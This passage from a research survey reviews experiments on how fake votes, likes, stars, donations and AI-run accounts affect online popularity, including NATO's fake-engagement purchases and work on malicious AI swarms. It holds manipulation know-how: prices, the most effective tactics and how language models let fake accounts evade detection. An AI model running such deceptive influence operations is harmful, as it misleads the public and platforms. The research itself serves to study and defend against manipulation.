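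None of these experiments ran long enough to show a full recovery, so van de Rijt ran one that did. It recorded 27,859 choices by 5,068 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each of the seven questions offered two options, such as two works by unknown artists or two movie stars imagined as candidates for president. When people saw no vote counts, 31% to 41% chose the weaker option, depending on the question. In the main condition, van de Rijt gave the weaker option a false starting count of 100 to 138 votes and the other option 7 to 9, so the weaker option began with about 93% of the votes.

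The first 100 people chose the promoted option about half the time, and the next 100 somewhat less often. After that, the better option won consistently, and by the end it led in all seven questions. Overall, 34% to 43% of people in this condition chose the weaker option, close to the shares among people who saw no counts. Van de Rijt detected a difference between the two conditions in only one question.

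Those figures allow a rough estimate of how long false votes could keep a weaker option ahead. If half of the first 100 people choose it, then 45% of the next 100 and 40% of everyone after that, about 120 false votes would keep it ahead for about 700 real choices.

### Playing a song and keeping it

The drop in downloads after the reversal makes more sense if visitors to Music Lab made two decisions. In *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012) separated the choice of which song to play from the choice of whether to download it. They concluded that the download counts influenced only which songs people played, and that the decision to download a song after hearing it depended on the song itself.

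Krumme and colleagues tested this with a simulated market. In their model, a song's chance of being played next depends on the appeal of its title, its position on the screen and its download count. Its chance of being downloaded after a play stays fixed at the rate in the independent group, whatever the count. With one adjustable parameter for how strongly the counts influence plays, the model came close to the real worlds. In the sorted list, its average Gini coefficient was 0.52, against 0.51 in the experiment.

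That adjustable number implies that an average song's title attracted as many plays as about 19 downloads did in the grid, and as about 4 did in the sorted list. So on a new sorted chart with every count at zero, five fake downloads would more than double an average song's chance of a play, even without counting the effect of moving it up the page.

The raw totals mostly support the separation. Visitors who saw counts downloaded 30% of the songs they played in the grid, against 29% in the independent group. In the sorted list, the figures were 40% and 39%. The gap was larger among the older visitors in the third experiment, at 19% with counts and 14% without. The counts either persuaded some of them to download a song or led them to better songs, and the totals are not enough to tell which.

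Suppose that 500 of 1,000 visitors play the song at the top of the list and 50 play one in the middle, roughly as in the sorted layout. Half of those who play a good song download it, and a fifth of those who play a weak song do. With the good song on top and the weak one in the middle, the good song gets 250 downloads and the weak one gets 10. If the weak song's band fakes its way to the top and the good song drops to the middle, the weak song gets 100 downloads and the good one gets 25. The faking increases the weak song's downloads tenfold but cuts the two songs' combined downloads by more than half, from 260 to 125.

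The good song in this example can still recover. Van de Rijt points out that neighboring places on a list get nearly the same number of plays. A good song in 25th place only has to beat the song in 24th, which almost as many people play but fewer keep, so it can climb one place at a time.

How far it would climb is less certain. Krumme and colleagues ran their simulation of the sorted list for 100,000 plays, about 40 times as many as each world had in the real experiment. Downloads rose from about 39 to 51 per 100 plays, so the simulated listeners were finding better songs. But the disagreement between worlds fell only from 0.012 to 0.0083, whereas in simulated worlds without counts it fell to about 1% of its starting value. In the model, songs that people want to keep do tend to become more popular, but the most popular songs still differ from run to run.

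### When a small lead is enough

Van de Rijt later helped work out why some experiments do lock in. *The marginal majority effect* (Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared van de Rijt's seven questions with two other sets of experiments on two quantities. The gap in appeal is how many more people choose the better option when the two options are tied. The jump is how much an option's chance of being chosen rises when it goes from just behind to just ahead. If the jump is larger than the gap, the worse option can stay ahead permanently.

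If 45% of people choose the worse option when the counts are level, it trails the better one by 10 percentage points. If moving from slightly behind to slightly ahead raises its share of choices by 20 points, from 35% to 55%, a slight lead tends to grow, because 55% of new choices is more than the option's existing share. Gelastopoulos and colleagues calculate that with these numbers the worse option ends up ahead at least 13% of the time, even with no cheating. A seeder can make this much more likely by adding enough votes at the start to put it ahead.

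The rule fits the experiments well. The less appealing option finished ahead in at least one trial in 28 of the 29 questions where the jump exceeded the gap, but in only 5 of the other 26. The rule also explains why van de Rijt's own trials all recovered. Four of the seven questions showed a jump, of between 5.5 and 17 points, but the gaps in appeal ranged from about 19 to 38 points. In a preprint of the same paper, Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues (2024) judged that lock-in would probably have occurred if the paired options had been closer in appeal.

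Lock-in was most common in an experiment on political opinions. Participants learned whether Democrats or Republicans were more likely to agree with a statement but not by how much, and 19 of 20 statements locked in at least once. Someone who sees only which side is ahead can't tell when its lead shrinks from 95–5 to 55–45, and gets the same message until the other side takes the lead. Gelastopoulos and colleagues note that an algorithm can produce a similar jump by emphasizing how options rank in popularity. A "number one" label, for instance, looks the same however narrow the lead.

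Star ratings work differently because they display an average. Kontalexi, Gelastopoulos and Analytis (2025), in *Social Influence Distorts Ratings in Online Interfaces*, model raters who each blend their own opinion with the displayed average. If raters weight the two equally, their own opinions average 3 stars, and the first ten ratings are fake five-star ones, the average is still about 3.2 after 1,000 ratings, compared with 3.02 if raters ignored the displayed average. The distortion fades as ratings accumulate. Early ratings can determine the long-run average only if how strongly the displayed average influences people depends on its value. In one such simulation, the average rating from 10,000 people with sharply divided opinions settled at one of two values, depending only on the order in which they arrived.

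### From 48 songs to a feed

Every Music Lab visitor could reach every song by scrolling, which let the best song recover from the bottom of the list. Of the experiment's assumptions, this one fits a feed worst. Krumme and colleagues found that popularity affects which songs people sample, and in a feed, software does much of that selection before the viewer arrives.

Van de Rijt's experiment comes closer in the version where each person saw only the picks of two earlier participants. In the two questions where the weaker option locked in, 54% and 55% of the people who saw both options chose it, compared with 40% and 31% when no counts were shown.

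In the other five questions, 35% to 43% of those with a real choice picked the weaker option, so its lead was shrinking, but so slowly that in practice the seeder wins those questions too. Modern art had the lowest figure, about 35%. Even at that rate, the better picture would need roughly half a million choices to draw level, compared with an estimated 700 or so in the condition where everyone saw both.

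Salganik and Watts ask what would have happened with 48,000 songs instead of 48. In the sorted-list experiment, visitors to each world played songs about 2,500 times in all, or more than 50 times per song. With the same number of plays spread over 48,000 songs, at least 94% of the songs would never have been played, whatever the layout, and nobody could have discovered how good they were. A large platform has far more visitors but also far more items, and new ones arrive all the time.

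A feed is also better at correcting the promotion of a dull post than the loss of a good one. If fake engagement lifts a dull post, real people see it and scroll past, which gives the software some evidence against it. The post it pushed out has no viewers, so the software gets no evidence that people would have preferred it. Music Lab's visitors could correct both errors because the page still listed the lowest-ranked songs.

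## Seeding votes, likes and stars on live websites

Music Lab's researchers built their own site and controlled everything a visitor saw. On an ordinary website, users have other things to do and each item competes with thousands of others, so the people who would act on a false vote may never see it. Several teams have tested false approval on such sites by adding votes, donations, stars or downloads to real items and watching how other users responded. They chose the items at random because an item that collects early votes on its own may be better than the rest.

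In an early test in 1996, Hanson and Putler raised the download counters of software titles at random. Users became significantly more likely to download the titles whose counters had risen most, according to *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2016). This suggests that a larger false count has a larger effect, but researchers since then have mostly found that the first sign of approval produces most of the effect.

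### One vote on a comment

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social influence bias*, tested the effect of a single false vote on a news site where users comment on stories and vote the comments up or down. They could not name the site for legal reasons, but Aral said it worked much like Reddit, according to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*. Over five months, the researchers gave each of 101,281 new comments a false up-vote, a false down-vote or no vote as soon as it appeared. According to a news story on Observatório da Imprensa, a Brazilian website, 4,049 comments received false up-votes and 1,942 received false down-votes, which left about 95,000 for comparison.

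The first person to view a comment with a false up-vote was 32% more likely to vote it up and no more likely to vote it down. In the end, these comments scored 25% higher than those in the comparison group.

The percentage gains were small in absolute terms because the comments received few votes. Live Science's *Why Positive Online Ratings Hold Surprising Sway* reports more than 10 million views and 308,000 later votes, or about three votes per comment. A comment's score is its up-votes minus its down-votes, so the average score was at most about three. A 25% gain therefore means that each false up-vote added less than one real vote to the score on average.

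A false down-vote had no lasting effect. It led more people to vote the comment down but even more to vote it up, and the two reactions canceled out. Watts, one of the Music Lab researchers, told MIT News this would be easier to explain if the site's users leaned toward positive votes in general.

A false up-vote might change who votes on a comment or how the same people vote. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that the team could distinguish these effects because it observed the same users many times. The false votes drew attention to a comment and brought in more votes, but the researchers found little evidence that they attracted a different kind of voter. Similar users did give a larger share of up-votes, which means that some people changed their opinion of the comment.

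Glenski and Weninger note that this site ordered comments only by time. A vote could not move a comment up the page, so the 25% gain mostly reflects the effect of showing a higher vote count. The false up-vote raised scores under stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not under those about economics, IT, general news or "fun".

### The same vote when the score sets the order

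On Reddit, users submit posts to thousands of topic forums and vote on them, and a higher score moves a post up the page. A false vote can therefore change a post's position as well as the score users see. Glenski and Weninger tested this between September 2013 and January 2014. Every two minutes, a program picked the newest post on the site and, at random, voted it up, voted it down or left it alone. Another program did the same with new comments on a fast-rising post. The vote came at once or after a delay of up to an hour. Four days later, the researchers recorded each score and subtracted their own vote. They cast about 129,000 votes, and their regular checks found no sign that Reddit had blocked them.

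| | Effect on a post's final score | Effect on a comment's final score |
|---|---|---|
| One false up-vote | 11% higher | No reliable change |
| One false down-vote | 5% lower | 37% lower |

Half of the posts ended with a score of 2 or less and most comments received no votes, so these averages mostly reflect the minority of items that attracted an audience. A false up-vote raised a post's chance of reaching a score of 2,000 by about 25%, but this estimate is rough because few posts score that high. A vote cast an hour late worked almost as well as an immediate one for posts, while for comments the effect faded as the delay grew.

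Glenski and Weninger attribute the gain for posts largely to better positions on the page, but they did not record those positions. Even if they are right, the ranking did not make a false up-vote unusually powerful, since the gain was 11% on Reddit and 25% on the site that ordered comments by time. The two sites differ in too many ways for an exact comparison, but these results are no reason to assume that a ranking always amplifies a small false signal.

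The ranking may matter more for false down-votes. Reddit shows only the top 200 comments in a thread by default, and Glenski and Weninger suspect that a single down-vote often pushed a comment below that cutoff. On the time-ordered site, people still saw comments the researchers had voted down, and many voted them back up. Readers can't do that for comments they never see. In a long comment thread, a manipulator may therefore gain more by voting down rivals than by voting up their own comment.

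### The first signal and the fourth

*Success breeds success up to a point* (Healy, 2014) describes, with long quotations, experiments that van de Rijt and three colleagues ran on four websites and published in 2014. On Kickstarter, where people pledge money to projects, the researchers picked 200 new projects that had no donors and donated to 100 of them. Of those 100, 70% later received money from someone else, compared with 39% of the others, and the average number of later donations was 2.49, compared with 1.11. On Epinions, a site for product reviews, they rated some new reviews "very helpful". Two weeks later, those reviews had received an average of 14.9 further positive ratings, compared with 11.4 for the rest.

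The researchers then varied the amount of false support they gave to Kickstarter projects. Some projects received nothing, some received 1% of their funding goal from one donor, and some received 4% from four donors. The share that attracted at least one more donor was 32% with no false donor, 74% with one and 87% with four. The last two figures did not differ significantly.

Van de Rijt's later reanalysis also gives the total number of donations. Projects with one false donor received about 4.3 times as many donations as projects with none, and projects with four received about 8.2 times as many. The first false donor therefore added 3.3 times the donations that projects without false donors received, and each of the next three added about 1.3 times on average. On Epinions, four false ratings drew slightly fewer real ratings than one did. A single donor shows that somebody found the project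 worth backing, and the next three add little new information.

Van de Rijt reports that projects with false donors were no more likely to reach their funding goal. The false donations attracted more donors but not enough money to change the outcome.

Seeding had much less effect on petitions. On the petition site Change.org, the researchers added a dozen signatures to 100 of 200 new petitions, and the effect was weak. Van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues repeated the test in 2016 with 400 nearly identical petitions and a wider range of false signature counts. Their paper, *Success breeds success in collective political behavior*, reports that signing rose steadily with the number of false signatures, but not by much.

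The largest experiment on this question used real likes. Huang and Lin (2025), in *Do More Likes Lead to More Clicks*, analyzed 5.5 million views of 82 ads on WeChat, the Chinese messaging and social media app, according to HKUST, the Hong Kong university where Lin works. The app randomly showed viewers no likes, one like or all the likes the ad had collected. The first visible like raised both the rate of likes and the rate of clicks by nearly one percentage point, a large change for ads, which few people respond to. Showing more likes raised the rate of likes further but not the rate of clicks.

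Huang and Lin attribute the difference between likes and clicks to who can see each action. People may like an ad to fit in, since others can see the like. Clicks are private, and people learn little from the number of likes if they suspect that others liked the ad only to fit in. Additional likes did bring more clicks to lesser-known brands, about which viewers had little other information.

A few fake likes may therefore lead people to add real ones out of politeness. These real likes can raise an item's rank even if no more people want to read it, and filters for fake accounts would not catch them.

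### Separating position from the number

On Reddit, Glenski and Weninger could not tell whether a false vote worked through the number shown or through the post's position. Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *The Ranking Effect*, separated the two using screenshots of Reddit's page of popular posts instead of the live site. They made versions with the same ten posts in different positions. Half of the versions showed the numbers of upvotes and comments, and half hid them. Each of the 585 participants viewed three of these pages and had two minutes per page to pick one to three posts they wanted to read more about.

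The odds that a participant picked a post were about 40% lower when it was in the bottom half of the page than when it was at the top. The post in first place received 13.3% of all picks, while posts in places six to ten received about 8.7% each. Yet only 4.6% of participants named position as a reason for their choices, so most did not notice its influence.

Visible upvote counts had no detectable effect on which posts participants picked. The researchers' test of showing the counts is weak, because participants had to pick one to three posts either way, so numbers on every post could hardly raise the total. A better test is whether posts with more upvotes were picked more often when the counts became visible. Each additional 1,000 visible upvotes raised a post's odds of being picked by an estimated 0.3%, with a plausible range from a 0.6% fall to a 1.2% rise. Moving down one place on the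 page lowered the odds by 6.6%. Even at the top of the plausible range, a post would need about 5,700 more visible upvotes to offset being one place lower.

Counts can still matter. Every post in the experiment had already reached the popular page, so the choice was between posts with a lot of upvotes and posts with even more. *How many others have shared this* (Epstein, Lin and colleagues, 2022) tested smaller counts. It showed 628 Americans a mock feed of 120 posts with random counts, typically around 20 likes and a few shares. People were more likely to like and share the posts with higher counts, but the effect was small. Each step up the study's logarithmic scale raised the chance of sharing a post by 0.7 percentage points, from a base of about 5%.

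The two results fit the pattern from Kickstarter and WeChat, where the first few approvals had the most effect. Someone who wants to impress people directly needs only a few fake likes, and more are useful mainly if they raise the post's ranking.

### Awards from people and bots

False approval can also influence the person who made the item. Someone who receives praise may post more, so a manipulator could use praise to encourage the kind of material they want to see. In *Experimental Study of Informal Rewards in Peer Production*, Restivo and van de Rijt (2012) gave barnstars, badges that Wikipedia editors award one another, to randomly chosen editors among the site's most productive 1%. Their median output was 60% higher than that of editors who received nothing, and the difference lasted throughout the 90 days of observation. Twelve of them later received another barnstar from someone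 else, compared with two in the comparison group.

Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026), in *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, tried something similar on Reddit between April 2025 and January 2026 and found no such benefit. They created one account that looked human and another that openly described itself as a bot. Each gave paid Reddit awards, worth a dollar, to recent posts and comments by relatively inexperienced users, with a short message that either praised the user's logic, empathy or moral integrity or explained that the post had won a lottery. Including a group that received nothing, the experiment had nine conditions and 2,442 cases.

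In the next 12 hours, none of the awards led people to post significantly more than the comparison group. People who won the bot's lottery posted less and wrote shorter texts. Recipients were more likely to thank the apparent human than the bot, so at least some of them noticed who had given the award.

Oda and colleagues caution that about 270 cases in each condition may have been too few to detect a weak effect. They also did not correct for the number of comparisons they made, so the drop after the bot's lottery may be due to chance. In an earlier Reddit experiment with a sample three times as large, anonymous awards did encourage people. Reddit has since replaced its award system with a more commercial one, which Oda and colleagues suggest may have made awards less meaningful. They also speculate that people now discount low-effort gestures online because they expect bots to make them.

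### Stars and downloads that changed nothing

Software developers often choose between free packages by popularity. An attacker could exploit this by buying popularity for a package that contains malicious code. Shen, Sood and Weitzel (2026), in *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, tested whether a modest amount of false popularity leads developers to adopt a package. They ran one experiment on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, and another on the Python Package Index (PyPI), from which developers install Python packages.

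GitHub users can "star" a project, much as they would like a social media post. The researchers found 622 packages that had just appeared on PyPI in late April 2023 and had a public GitHub page. Star counts should matter most for new packages because they have no track record. The researchers randomly chose 100 of these packages and had 20 GitHub users, themselves and people they knew, star them. For 25 of the 100, they also bought 50 stars each from an online shop. The median number of stars had been zero, and it rose by 20 for packages without bought stars and by 69 for those with them.

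They then followed downloads until October. The median package with false stars had no more downloads than the median package without them, one month after the stars arrived or at any of four later checks. The false stars did not attract real ones, and developers did not contribute more code, report more problems or make more copies of the projects to work on.

In the PyPI experiment, the researchers selected 4,823 of 23,965 packages that had at least five downloads and used a script to download each one 100 times over a few days in June 2023. This raised the median count of the selected packages from about 20 to about 100. The gap between these packages and the rest then stayed between 72 and 75 downloads for four months, whereas it would have kept growing if the higher count had attracted developers. The gap plausibly grew or shrank by no more than a tenth of a download per day, so 100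 false downloads brought the median package at most about 15 real ones over 145 days.

The average is much less informative than the median because a few very popular packages dominate it. The researchers cannot rule out an average gain of up to 4,211 downloads per day. They also note that a malicious package does its damage as soon as one important organization installs it, and that almost no experiment could detect such a rare effect.

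Shen and colleagues designed the GitHub experiment to exclude ranking effects. Stars can help a project reach GitHub's "trending" page, and they also appear in the feeds of the starring user's followers. The researchers therefore added too few stars for any project to trend, and used accounts whose followers had unrelated interests or were probably fake themselves. As a result, the experiment tests whether stars make developers who are already looking at a project trust it more, not whether stars bring more developers to the page.

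The researchers list other reasons for caution:

- **Dose.** They added stars and downloads once, in small numbers, for ethical reasons. A commercial campaign would add more and keep adding. GitHub also appears to have removed the bought stars later, since the median in the group that had received them fell from about 70 to 22.
- **Power.** Only 25 packages received the larger dose of stars. The researchers found no sign that stars mattered more for complicated packages, but they estimate that a reliable test of such differences would need a sample roughly 16 times as large.
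- **Agentic coding.** AI tools increasingly choose and install packages with little human oversight. A developer may read the documentation before trusting a package, but such a tool may not. The researchers did not test this, and they propose experiments that show coding agents the same packages with different star counts.

The design has two more limits. PyPI releases its download figures as a public dataset, and developers who never look them up cannot respond to them. A package with 20 downloads also has few visitors, so even a persuasive number could have influenced only a few people.

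### What decides whether a false signal works

Several of these experiments allow a rough estimate of how many real responses each false signal drew.

| Experiment | False signals per item | Real responses gained per item | Gained per false signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epinions reviews | 1 rating | 3.5 ratings | 3.5 |
| Epinions reviews | 4 ratings | About 2 ratings | About 0.5 |
| Kickstarter projects | 1 donation | 1.4 donations | 1.4 |
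| Comments on the news site | 1 up-vote | Less than 1 vote | Less than 1 |
| PyPI packages (median) | 100 downloads | At most about 15 downloads | At most about 0.15 |

One explanation for these differences is that some bad choices do more harm than others. Voting for a dull comment does no harm, while a bad package can break a program or let in an attacker. Shen and colleagues argue that developers therefore look past the star count to the documentation, the code and how quickly the maintainers respond to problems. They may also distrust stars because anyone can buy them. The researchers see support in the news-site experiment, where a false up-vote had no effect under stories about IT. But it had no effect under "fun" stories either, where a bad choice is harmless, so this evidence is weak.

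Kickstarter seems a weak counterexample, even though people there responded strongly to a false donor and were spending money. It collects pledges only if a project reaches its goal, so backing a project that nobody else supports usually costs nothing. The backer's main risk is that the project is funded and then disappoints.

The herding models also suggest that false approval works best where people cannot easily judge quality. The WeChat result for lesser-known brands fits that. The GitHub result fits it less well, because a new package is hard to judge, so its potential users should have been especially open to influence. Either the consequences of a mistake mattered more than the difficulty of judging, or too few people saw the stars for any influence to show.

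The third factor is whether the false signal changes the item's position. Visible counts alone produced a clear effect on the news site, a small one in Epstein and colleagues' mock feed and none that Chan and colleagues could detect among popular posts. Position mattered in Chan and colleagues' experiment whether or not participants saw any counts. They also cite Maldeniya and colleagues, who found that projects received much more attention after they appeared on GitHub's trending page. Shen and colleagues' experiment excluded this route, so their result is good evidence that a few dozen stars do not persuade developers, but not much evidence about a campaign large enough to put a project on that page. Shen and colleagues report that some sellers charge as little as 10 cents per star. At that price, $500 would buy 5,000 stars, more than 70 times the larger dose in their experiment.

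## The supply of fake engagement: NATO's purchases, AI-run accounts and the closure of Digg

The GitHub and PyPI experiments added a few dozen stars or a hundred downloads to each package, far less than a determined seeder could buy. Researchers at the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a NATO-accredited institute in Riga, have regularly tested the commercial supply since 2019 by buying fake engagement for their own posts. They record its price, how fast it arrives and how much of it the platforms remove.

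### What a few hundred euros buys

*Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) describes the round of purchases that ran from September to November 2025. The team registered 28 fake accounts, four each on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X, YouTube, Bluesky and the Russian network VKontakte, and published 126 non-political posts. Ten sellers then delivered 37,814 likes, 27,653 views, 17,553 comments and 16,025 shares, 99,045 in total. The researchers' summary gives the total as more than 100,000, perhaps because the team also ordered followers. The researchers identified 30,011 accounts behind the engagement.

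The report gives 252 euros as the cost of these 99,045 units in one passage and as the cost of a separate test with advertisements in another. The second version fits the itemized costs better, since the team spent 130 euros on the ads and 121 euros on fake comments beneath them. The purchase was cheap either way, since the team paid the ten sellers about $230 in total.

A buyer could get 156,000 fake views on X for 10 euros. A ready-made fake account cost less than one cent on Instagram and about 72 cents on VKontakte, the most expensive platform. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues treat a high price as a sign that a platform makes fake accounts hard to create.

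The team ran the test ads from fake accounts, most of them bought ready to advertise, and paid the platforms to show them. The 130 euros brought 206,234 views, or nearly 16,000 for every 10 euros, but only 200 likes. Ads are therefore a cheap, legal alternative to buying fake likes for exposure. Fake likes are the better purchase only if they bring more real views per euro, or if the buyer wants a post that looks popular and carries no "sponsored" label.

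Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit traced payments to four of the ten sellers, and one seller, apparently based in Russia, received about $265,000 between September 2023 and October 2025. Its income was highest in 2024, when many countries held elections, and fell sharply afterwards.

### What was left after a month

The researchers checked the engagement four weeks after the purchase and the accounts five weeks after it.

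| Platform | Fake accounts removed, 2025 | Fake engagement left, 2024 | Fake engagement left, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 82% | 62% | 43% |
| YouTube | 55% | 79% | 56% |
| VKontakte | 96% | 99% | 70% |
| Facebook | 39% | 93% | 79% |
| TikTok | 4% | Nearly 100% | 68% or 83% |
| Instagram | 22% | 99% | 84% |
| Bluesky | 55% | Not tested | 100% |

TikTok has two figures because Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues give 83.13% in their text and 68.13% in their table. They group TikTok with Instagram among the weaker platforms, which fits the higher figure, but also list it among the three platforms that improved most, which fits the lower one. Across the seven platforms, an average of 74% of the fake engagement survived if the higher figure is right, or 72% if the lower one is.

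The platforms have improved at removing fake accounts. They removed an average of 50.4%, up from about 20% in 2021, 14% in 2022 and 13% in 2024. Between 2020 and 2024, X was the only platform that removed more than 22% of the fake engagement in any round. User reports still had little effect. When the researchers reported a sample of the fake accounts, no platform removed more than a quarter of them within five days. TikTok deleted the fake engagement only on the posts that the researchers showed it.

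Removing an account often left its likes in place. VKontakte deleted 96% of the accounts, yet 70% of the engagement stayed. Bluesky deleted more than half of the accounts but none of the engagement.

These figures measure delivery and removal, but they do not show whether the fakes won extra reach, because the researchers did not compare how many real people saw posts with and without bought engagement. For example, one platform could leave a fake like on display but ignore it in the ranking, while another could delete the like only after the ranking had used it. The second platform would look better in the table, although a seeder would gain more there.

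About 76.5% of the ordered engagement arrived within 72 hours, compared with 96% in 2024. X's 2025 code dropped posts from the main ranking after 48 hours, so a fake like that X deleted in the third week had already had any effect it could have on that ranking. Slower delivery may hurt seeders more than later deletion does. Evidence about reach has to come from real campaigns, such as the one on TikTok before Romania's 2024 presidential election.

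### Accounts that join the conversation

Most of the accounts in the NATO experiment liked, followed or shared to order. The same accounts also promoted cryptocurrency scams and, increasingly, political and military content. Detectors find such accounts by looking for similarity, since 50 accounts that post the same sentence within a minute are almost certainly not independent. A language model can remove this clue by giving every account its own wording, posting rhythm and personal history. It can also write replies that fit the conversation.

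The NATO team tested how much human work AI-made content requires. OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o wrote the posts, an image service illustrated them with the same invented character, and scheduling software published them on every platform in the experiment. After the initial setup, nobody had to intervene. The accounts only published posts and did not hold conversations or adapt to reactions.

For the same report, Cyabra, a company that analyzes fake accounts, compared the behavior of accounts from 2018 to 2023 with that of accounts from 2024 and 2025. The older ones mostly interacted with one another and relied on hashtags, while the newer ones wrote relevant comments under posts by journalists, influencers and public figures. Such a comment reaches the post's existing audience, so the fake account doesn't need to get its own post ranked highly. Among 3,622 profiles that discussed the Russian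 drones that entered Polish airspace in September 2025, Cyabra classified 22% as fake. Cyabra's own analysts did the only validation that Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues describe, and nobody measured whether the comments changed readers' minds.

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) describes what such accounts could become. It defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying their wording, adapt to people's reactions in real time, need little human oversight and can work across platforms.

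Their main concern for public opinion is synthetic consensus. The agents would plant the same view in many separate communities, like one another's posts and write in each community's style. Readers would then see agreement among people who appear to have nothing in common.

The herding models show why fake engagement is so much more persuasive when it looks independent. When impressions are right 70% of the time, ten independent favorable ones multiply the odds that an item is good by more than 4,700. If one operator wrote all ten and would have praised the item whatever its quality, they provide no evidence. A reader who believes they are independent still becomes almost certain that the item is good. A like count can mislead in the same way, but ten comments that each give a different reason look more like ten separate judgments.

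Much of the article is a forecast, and Schroeder and colleagues call the harms "conditional claims that may materialize". The prediction that one operator could run thousands of personas and millions of small experiments on wording belongs in this category. They do not point to an operation that meets their whole definition. The cases that have already occurred are more limited:

- **Fabricated media.** Deepfakes appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States.
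- **Material for machines.** The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network copied articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently so that AI developers would collect them as training data.
- **AI-enhanced accounts.** In July 2024, the US Justice Department announced that it had disrupted a Russia-linked operation with 968 X accounts that impersonated Americans. The *Science* authors mention it in another article, which the user wonderingwanderer reposted on the discussion site Lemmy.

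None of these cases shows that AI-run accounts created a consensus that real people then joined. The best-measured earlier operation was run by people at Russia's Internet Research Agency on Twitter in 2016. One percent of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no change in opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues attribute this partly to the cost and slowness of human labor, which AI reduces. That is plausible, but the same data would also fit if most people ignore strangers' political posts, and making posts cheaper to produce would not change that.

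Public awareness of fakes could limit synthetic consensus, as it limits false cascades in the herding models. Schroeder and colleagues report growing skepticism toward unverified content, but warn that this skepticism also extends to real people, whom others may accuse of being bots.

### What real followers are worth to a fake account

Truong, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying the vulnerabilities of the online public square to adversarial manipulation tactics*, used a simulation at Indiana University to compare ways of spreading bad content. They took 10,006 accounts and their follower links from Twitter data collected in June 2017. Each account followed about 180 others on average. They then added about 500 fake accounts.

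Each simulated user has a feed with the 15 most recent posts from the accounts they follow. When it is a user's turn, they write something new half of the time and otherwise reshare a post from the feed. The chance that they pick a particular post is proportional to

appeal × engagement × recency

A post's engagement is the number of times the accounts a user follows have shared it. Every post also has a quality score between 0 and 1, which does not affect how often people share it. Posts by real users usually score high, and posts by fake accounts always score 0. The researchers ran the simulation until the average quality in real users' feeds settled, then compared it with a run without fake accounts.

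They varied three tactics. Infiltration is the chance that a real user follows any given fake account. Flooding is how much more exposure fake accounts' posts get than real users' posts. Deception is the share of fake accounts' posts that have the maximum appeal.

| Tactic | Quality of feeds, compared with no fakes |
|---|---|
| Infiltration of 10% | Less than half |
| Flooding, with 32 times the exposure | Less than 70% |
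| Deception, with maximum appeal for every fake post | About 70% |
| Infiltration with either of the others | About 40% |
| All three | About 30% |

Infiltration did the most harm, but the comparison depends on how many fakes each user follows. Real users who follow 10% of the fakes follow about 50 of them, so roughly a fifth of the accounts in their feeds are fake. Truong and colleagues tested flooding and deception alone at an infiltration of 1%, or about five fakes per user. Five fakes that reduce feed quality by about 30% may be more worthwhile for an operator than 50 that reduce it by more than half.

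The infiltration result also shows how much real users add to the damage. If a fifth of the followed accounts are fake and everyone posts equally often, about a fifth of the posts in a feed should be worthless. The simulated loss was more than twice that, apparently because real users reshared the fakes' posts to one another. The ranking rule adds to this spread, since each reshare by a followed account makes another more likely.

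Targeting random users worked better than targeting influential ones, but only at high infiltration. When the fake accounts concentrated on users with many followers, their posts crowded into the same feeds, competed with one another and expired, while most other users saw few of them.

In the model, users never unfollow or block anyone, and all are equally willing to share a dull or dishonest post if it has enough appeal. Both simplifications favor the fake accounts. Another could work against them, because a feed in the model contains only posts that followed accounts wrote or shared, so a fake that nobody follows can do no harm. X had a similar limit in 2023, when a stranger's post normally appeared in a user's feed only if someone the user followed had liked the post or followed its author. A feed that picks strangers' posts by predicted engagement can show a fake's posts to people who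 have no such connection to it.

The simulated fake accounts do not use AI, and they do not have to earn their followers. Bought followers would not help them, because those are fake too. AI could make it easier to persuade real people to follow a fake account, since an account that chats pleasantly for months is more likely to win followers than one that only posts links. One of the researchers makes this connection in Stuff (2026), calling infiltration "by far the most effective" tactic and describing it as the way to create a false impression of broad agreement. The simulation measures only what people see, so it cannot show whether anyone would believe it.

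### A bot that people knew was a bot

Better evidence that an AI account can attract real engagement comes from Weibo, a Chinese site similar to X. Weibo itself runs an account called Comment Robot, which uses a language model to reply to users' posts. *Does Social Bot Help Socialize?* (Gao, Zhang and Lysyakov, 2025) studied what happened to posts that received one of the bot's comments.

*Research Finds AI-Powered Bots Increase Social Media Post Engagement* (2025), a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, reports on an analysis of more than 106,000 posts by 64,000 users in January 2024. The analysis focused on each user's first encounter with the bot. Posts with a bot comment received 23% more comments and 11% more likes. Much of the extra discussion was among people, who often replied to one another rather than to the bot.

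The bot did not choose posts at random but often favored less active users, although active users benefited more, so simply comparing posts with and without its comments would be misleading. *Does Social Bot Help Socialize?* corrects for this statistically and also reports a randomized online experiment with 348 active Weibo users, which confirmed that bot comments raise engagement. The paper attributes the effect in the experiment to both the bot's identity and the quality of its comments. Attractive, relevant comments with social cues worked best.

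The quality of the bot's replies varied a great deal. Global Voices' *Weibo introduces an AI ‘Comment Robot’ to boost engagement* (2024) reproduces an exchange in which a user wrote about lying in a grave and the bot answered "Good good good." Such a reply may still start a conversation, if only because people want to make fun of it.

Users can tell from Comment Robot's name that it is a bot, so its comments don't falsely suggest that an independent person liked a post. The comments probably work by giving people something to answer. If Weibo's ranking counts comments, they may also bring the post more viewers, and the figures from the live site would include that gain. Seeders could use the same method without deceiving anyone about a post's popularity, and hiding like counts would not stop them.

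As with the Reddit awards, the attention did not make authors more active overall, and they mainly wrote more posts related to the bot. A platform could still find a 23% rise in comments attractive, and Schroeder and colleagues point out that even hostile fake accounts inflate the engagement figures that platforms earn money from. That weakens a platform's motive to remove fake accounts, at least until users begin to leave.

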